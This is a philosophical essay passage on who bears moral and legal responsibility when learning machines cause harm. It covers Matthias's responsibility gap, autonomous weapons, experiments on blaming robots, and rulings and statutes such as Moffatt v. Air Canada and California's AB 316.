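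If self-government includes the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, it is much harder to find an agent that has it but isn't responsible for anything. A moral zombie would be the obvious candidate, but neither Semler nor Véliz could use it as a counterexample. Semler would say that it governs itself and can be responsible. Véliz would say that it isn't responsible, but she also doubts that it governs itself or responds to reasons. A counterexample would have to be an agent that really responds to moral reasons but is exempt from blame because it is unconscious or can't recognise its acts as its own.

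Effectiveness is irrelevant to this version of the claim, and intelligence matters only to the extent that an agent needs it to understand reasons.

An agent with all of these abilities is to blame for an act only if it also meets the knowledge condition for that act. Suppose the better controller opens the sluice one night while its camera is frozen on an image of an empty riverbank, and someone on the bank dies. The controller had no reason to suspect a fault, and it would have waited if it had known that someone was there. Véliz and Semler could agree that it isn't to blame for the death, whatever they think about its capacity for blame.

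## How responsibility is assigned when machines cause harm

Suppose the camera on an automated dam controller freezes one night and someone dies as a result. The controller isn't to blame. An engineer might be, if she ignored a warning about the camera. But if everyone who built, inspected and ran the system took all reasonable care, it seems that nobody is to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn would make such cases more common.

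### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias starts with how we usually assign responsibility for what a machine does. The operator learns from the manufacturer's manual how the machine will behave, which gives her control over it. If it behaves as described, she is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. The same rule applies to a candle, even though its manual is unwritten. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

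Machines that learn don't fit this scheme, because they keep changing after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines an improved version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can alter the way it walks. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the flat and injures a small child. The parents only switched it on, and the manufacturer never programmed it to gallop. In another example, a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the meeting she misses costs a lot of money. Because such a system learns by trial and error, the manufacturer can't remove all the errors without also stopping it from learning.

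Matthias thinks programmers have gradually given up control as their methods have changed.

| Method | What people determine | What they can't check or predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary program | every instruction | very little, since they can find an error and correct it |
| Neural network | its structure and training examples | what it has learned, except by testing it |
| Reinforcement learning during use | its goal and how it learns | how it will behave after its next change |
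| Genetic programming, in which programs evolve | how programs vary and which survive | the program that results |

Some of this is out of date. Researchers can now examine parts of what a neural network has learned, as they did in the experiment on the capital of Texas, and a language model's parameters normally don't change while people use it. But nobody can predict everything a model will do, especially when it works through a long task with tools, so the problem Matthias described remains.

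He concludes that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for acts of machines they couldn't sufficiently control. He also thinks we won't give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work. We therefore have to find some way of dealing with the gap in both morality and law.

It is tempting to fill the gap with the machine itself:

1. For every harm that a learning machine causes, someone or something is morally responsible.
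2. For some of these harms, no human is.
3. So for those harms, the machine is.

Matthias doesn't argue this. He says the gap concerns the human side of the relationship, and he leaves aside whether machines are really intelligent. He does write that we must attribute some errors to the machine rather than to its designer or operator, but he may mean only that the errors came from what the machine had learned.

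One of his own examples shows that the first premise is false. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible for the loss, and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. If the vehicle had instead been steering itself, using what it had learned about the terrain, the technician again wouldn't be responsible, but that would be no evidence that the vehicle was.

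### Answering for the decision to use a machine

The second premise is also weaker than Matthias suggests. He argues that a manufacturer can't be responsible for a particular act it couldn't predict or prevent. But people can be responsible for a risk without knowing exactly what will result. A man who drops bricks from a bridge onto a motorway is responsible for the harm he causes, even though he doesn't know which car he will hit.

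Suppose a company knows that its delivery robots injure someone about once in every 100,000 deliveries. If it makes a million deliveries a year, it should expect about ten injuries, though it can't say whom the robots will hurt or when. The company therefore knows what risk it is imposing on people, even without a guarantee that a machine won't go wrong. Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind because they don't provide that guarantee.

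Whether the company is to blame depends on what else it could have done. If a cheap sensor would have prevented most of the injuries, it is to blame for not fitting one. If the company has taken every reasonable precaution and the robots hurt fewer people than bicycle couriers did, the remaining injuries may be accidents for which no one is to blame, like the loss of the Mars vehicle. The company might still owe the victims compensation.

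Matthias accepts that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without a proper warning, but he distinguishes this from being responsible for an executive's half-hour wait. For most practical purposes, though, we want someone to answer for the decision to sell or use the machine.

His argument is stronger when there is no safe alternative. He describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more likely. A healthy patient may suffer badly from a false alarm, but the designers made a sensible choice, and so did the clinic in choosing to use it if the patient would otherwise have had no test.

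Even if nobody is to blame for a misdiagnosis, the patient can reasonably ask why it happened. This is close to what Duff calls answerability. Someone at the clinic should be able to explain why the clinic uses the system, what the system's error rate is and what the clinic will do for patients who were misdiagnosed. If nobody can explain these things, there is a gap in answerability, and the clinic is to blame for it.

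### Responsibility for autonomous weapons

In 2019, a group of government experts meeting under a United Nations convention adopted the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use autonomous weapons because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. Like Sparrow's argument from punishment, this principle rules out blaming the machine but doesn't specify which humans are responsible.

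Miller (2025) argues that the unpredictability of autonomous weapons doesn't leave a gap in moral responsibility. If commanders or politicians knew, or should have known, that a weapon might behave unpredictably and used it anyway, they are responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew about the danger share the responsibility.

Miller illustrates shared responsibility with the example of a drone crew. A soldier reports that a man seems to be burying a bomb. An analyst confirms the report from the drone's video, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. None of them could have done this alone, and each acts on the understanding that the others will do their part towards a shared aim. According to Miller, each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

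Suppose the man was really a farmer digging a ditch, the analyst was too careless to notice, and the operator had good reason to trust her. Miller can still hold them jointly responsible for the farmer's death, because he distinguishes being responsible for an outcome from being blameworthy for it. But then we can use his account to identify who took part in the killing, not to divide the blame. For that we need to know what each person could have known and done, as we would if no machine were involved.

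Miller thinks that if software did the analyst's job, responsibility would stay with the humans. He says software can't share an aim with the crew because it can't act for the sake of anything. It also can't recognise moral properties such as innocence. At best it can follow a substitute rule, such as shooting only at weapon-carrying two-legged figures in light blue uniforms.

This argument is incomplete, because human soldiers can't perceive innocence directly either. They rely on clothes, weapons and behaviour. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller made the same point about recognising that somebody needs help. Miller would have to show that soldiers use these signs in a way no machine could. His conclusion about commanders doesn't depend on this argument. A commander who sends out a soldier she knows to be reckless is responsible for doing so, even though the soldier is a moral agent. The same would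 be true of a weapon, whether or not it could share the blame.

Miller's verdicts also depend on how much control people keep once they have activated a weapon.

| Type of weapon | What a human can do | Miller's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human in the loop | nothing fires unless a human decides that it should | acceptable in principle |
| Human on the loop | the weapon can fire without a human decision, but a human can override it | acceptable under strict conditions |
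| Human out of the loop | nobody can intervene | prohibit it |

Being able to override a weapon may not be enough to make its operator responsible for the harm it causes. In one of Miller's cases, a single attacker approaches so fast that only the machine can respond in time, and there are civilians nearby. The operator could press the override button, but he has no time to work out whether he should, so it would be unfair to blame him for failing to make that judgment. Miller assigns responsibility for the outcome to the commanders who jointly decided to deploy and use the weapon, since they could consider the danger in advance.

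He also suggests that armies can close gaps in responsibility by redesigning people's jobs. In the case of the missile that mistook an airport's weather radar for an air-defence battery, an army could make one officer responsible for checking the missile's list of signals against the radars of nearby airports. She would be to blame if she skipped the check, but there may still be nobody to blame if she does it properly and the airport installs a new radar an hour later. New duties can prevent harms that happen because a task was nobody's job, but they can't ensure that someone is to blame for every harm.

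Some philosophers would base responsibility on consent instead. In what they call a moral gambit, the people who design, build and use an autonomous weapon should accept responsibility in advance for whatever it does, including what nobody foresaw. Superiors couldn't impose this as part of a job, and anyone accepting it would need to understand the weapon and where it will operate. They allow the gambit only for weapons meant not to kill because, they argue, a person taking it with lethal weapons would be gambling with other people's lives.

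Accepting responsibility is admirable, but it doesn't make someone blameworthy. A teacher who offers to take the blame for a pupil's prank isn't guilty of it. If a commander was reckless to use an autonomous weapon, she is to blame for the harm it caused whether or not she agreed to accept responsibility. Otherwise she could escape blame by refusing to accept responsibility and using the weapon anyway. If using it was reasonable, her agreement can oblige her to explain what happened and make amends, but it doesn't make her blameworthy for the harm.

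### Experiments on blame

According to a report by Brown University (2014), the psychologists Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle tested whether ordinary people blame an agent because they think it has a soul or because they think it can choose.

In their first experiment, 197 online volunteers each read about one of five characters: a normal human, a human who couldn't use his thoughts to control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot. The character broke seven rules of varying seriousness. The volunteers rated how much blame it deserved for each, then said whether it had a soul and whether it had capacities such as making choices and forming intentions. They blamed the normal human and the cyborg most, and the robot and the human without self-control least, although most of them thought the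 human without self-control had a soul and the cyborg didn't.

The second experiment, with 124 new volunteers, used four characters who covered every combination.

| | Can choose | Can't choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a soul | normal human | human without self-control |
| Has no soul | cyborg | robot |

Although 68% of these volunteers said they believed in souls, whether a character had a soul had no independent effect on how much they blamed it. The ability to choose intentionally was again among the best predictors of blame. In the first experiment, freedom from other people's control was also among the best predictors.

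Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) later reported four studies of whether weakening people's general belief in free will makes them blame others less. Monroe and colleagues suggest that it has little or no effect because people judging an immoral act consider whether the particular agent was able to choose, rather than consulting their general belief.

These results suggest that people could come to blame a machine if they thought it could choose, as Brown University points out, but the results don't show that people would. The cyborg that people blamed had a human brain, and the robot in the second experiment couldn't choose. None of the four characters in that experiment was a wholly artificial agent that could choose, which is the case that matters most here.

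In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart told 347 people about an AI system that risks poisoning someone by using a new fertiliser. They described the system as more sophisticated to some groups than to others. People were willing to blame the system, and how much they blamed it depended strongly on whether they thought it knew about the risk. They were more willing to say it knew when it seemed to have greater cognitive abilities. The results also suggest that people shift blame from the human user to the system as it becomes more sophisticated.

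Véliz worries about this kind of shift. If the public blames clever machines instead of their owners, a company could benefit from making its product seem cleverer than it is. The experiment also shows how apparent intelligence can affect blame without itself being a basis for responsibility. People seem to treat apparent intelligence as a sign that the machine knew what it was doing.

Philosophers have reason to take people's judgments about responsibility seriously, because "responsible" is an ordinary word, and a theory on which it had nothing to do with choice or knowledge would probably be about something else. But a survey can only show what people look for in a responsible agent, not whether a given machine has it, just as people can understand the word "poisonous" without knowing whether a particular mushroom is safe to eat.

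Participants' judgments in these experiments also depend heavily on how the researchers describe the system. A participant who reads that a system has advanced abilities may reasonably suppose that it knows about a risk, but she cannot examine the system to find out whether its "knowledge" is more than a number in a table. She is judging the system as described, and a real machine may not match that description.

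### Asking how to include machines

Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should ask how far, and in what ways, people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, instead of asking which conditions a machine must meet to be a moral agent. For example, a hospital that uses a program to schedule operations has to decide, before philosophers agree about consciousness, whether the program must give reasons for postponing an operation, who may overrule it, and who will speak to the family if a patient dies.

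One view is that ethics should guide decisions about how we treat machines. Relevant considerations include the value of the machine's work, the harm it might do, and how treating it as a partner would affect the way people treat one another. Sven Nyholm's idea is that machines might share agency and responsibility with the people they work with. We might also change how we treat very advanced machines gradually, as we do with children as they grow up.

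Behdadi and Munthe recommend that when we are unsure whether something is a moral agent, we err on the side of treating it as one. This is plausible when we are worried about wronging a machine, but less plausible for blame. If we wrongly blame a robot, we may let the company that built it off too lightly. It isn't obvious that anyone suffers if we wrongly fail to blame the robot, although a robot that really was an agent might be entitled to have us argue with it rather than merely adjust it.

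The main objection to Behdadi and Munthe's proposal is that deciding whom to include in a practice already requires some view about who is fit for it. Suppose that blaming babies for crying at night made their parents calmer and kinder. We still shouldn't blame them, because a baby can't do wrong. Behdadi and Munthe themselves ask whether people who justify responsibility by its social value would have to hold infants responsible. The natural reply is that infants lack some ability that blame requires. But then we have to say what that ability is and whether a machine has it, which is the question the proposal was meant to avoid.

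A related difficulty has been called the demarcation problem. Any test that excludes machines may also exclude some humans who should count as moral agents, and any test that includes all those humans may also include machines that should not count. For example, requiring a moral agent to explain its reasons aloud would exclude a man who lost his speech after a stroke, while accepting an apology as sufficient would include a delivery robot that plays a recorded one. A better test would look for the understanding that explanations and apologies normally express, which again requires asking what the machine is like.

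Behdadi and Munthe could reply that many practices don't involve blame. We can require a program to record its reasons, correct it when it makes mistakes and take away its powers if it keeps making them, whatever we think about its moral status. Their approach works well for these decisions but less well for deciding whether to resent the program, because resentment implies that the program could have shown people more regard.

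### Autonomy as a legal defence

Legislators and judges have had to decide how to treat autonomous machines without settling what kind of thing they are. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. One long-term option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

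The European Parliament's proposal to give robots legal personality concerned who pays for the damage they cause, and Parliament didn't claim that robots could deserve blame. More than 150 experts nevertheless opposed the idea in a 2018 open letter. They argued that it overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, and they rejected the assumption that nobody could otherwise prove liability for the damage. The Commission never proposed legal personality for robots, and in an October 2020 resolution Parliament said there was no need to give it to AI systems.

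In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this for journeys already made, and the airline refused to refund the difference. When Moffatt took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him.

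In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. He ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is hard to fault the reasoning that a company is responsible for what its customers are told by a machine it chose to use.

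California has written a similar principle into law. Under Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

These exceptions allow part of Matthias's gap to remain. Suppose the parents of the child injured by the robot dog sue its manufacturer in California for negligence. The manufacturer can't defend itself merely by saying that the dog decided to gallop by itself. But it can present evidence that no careful engineer would have expected a walking robot to start galloping indoors. If the court agrees, it may find that the manufacturer was not negligent, and the parents may need another legal basis for their claim.

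The European Union's revised rules on product liability, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, apply to software as well as to physical goods. A victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the injury. In judging whether it was defective, a court has to consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Under these rules, the parents could win compensation for their child's injury even if no human was at fault, and the court wouldn't have to decide whether the dog was at fault.
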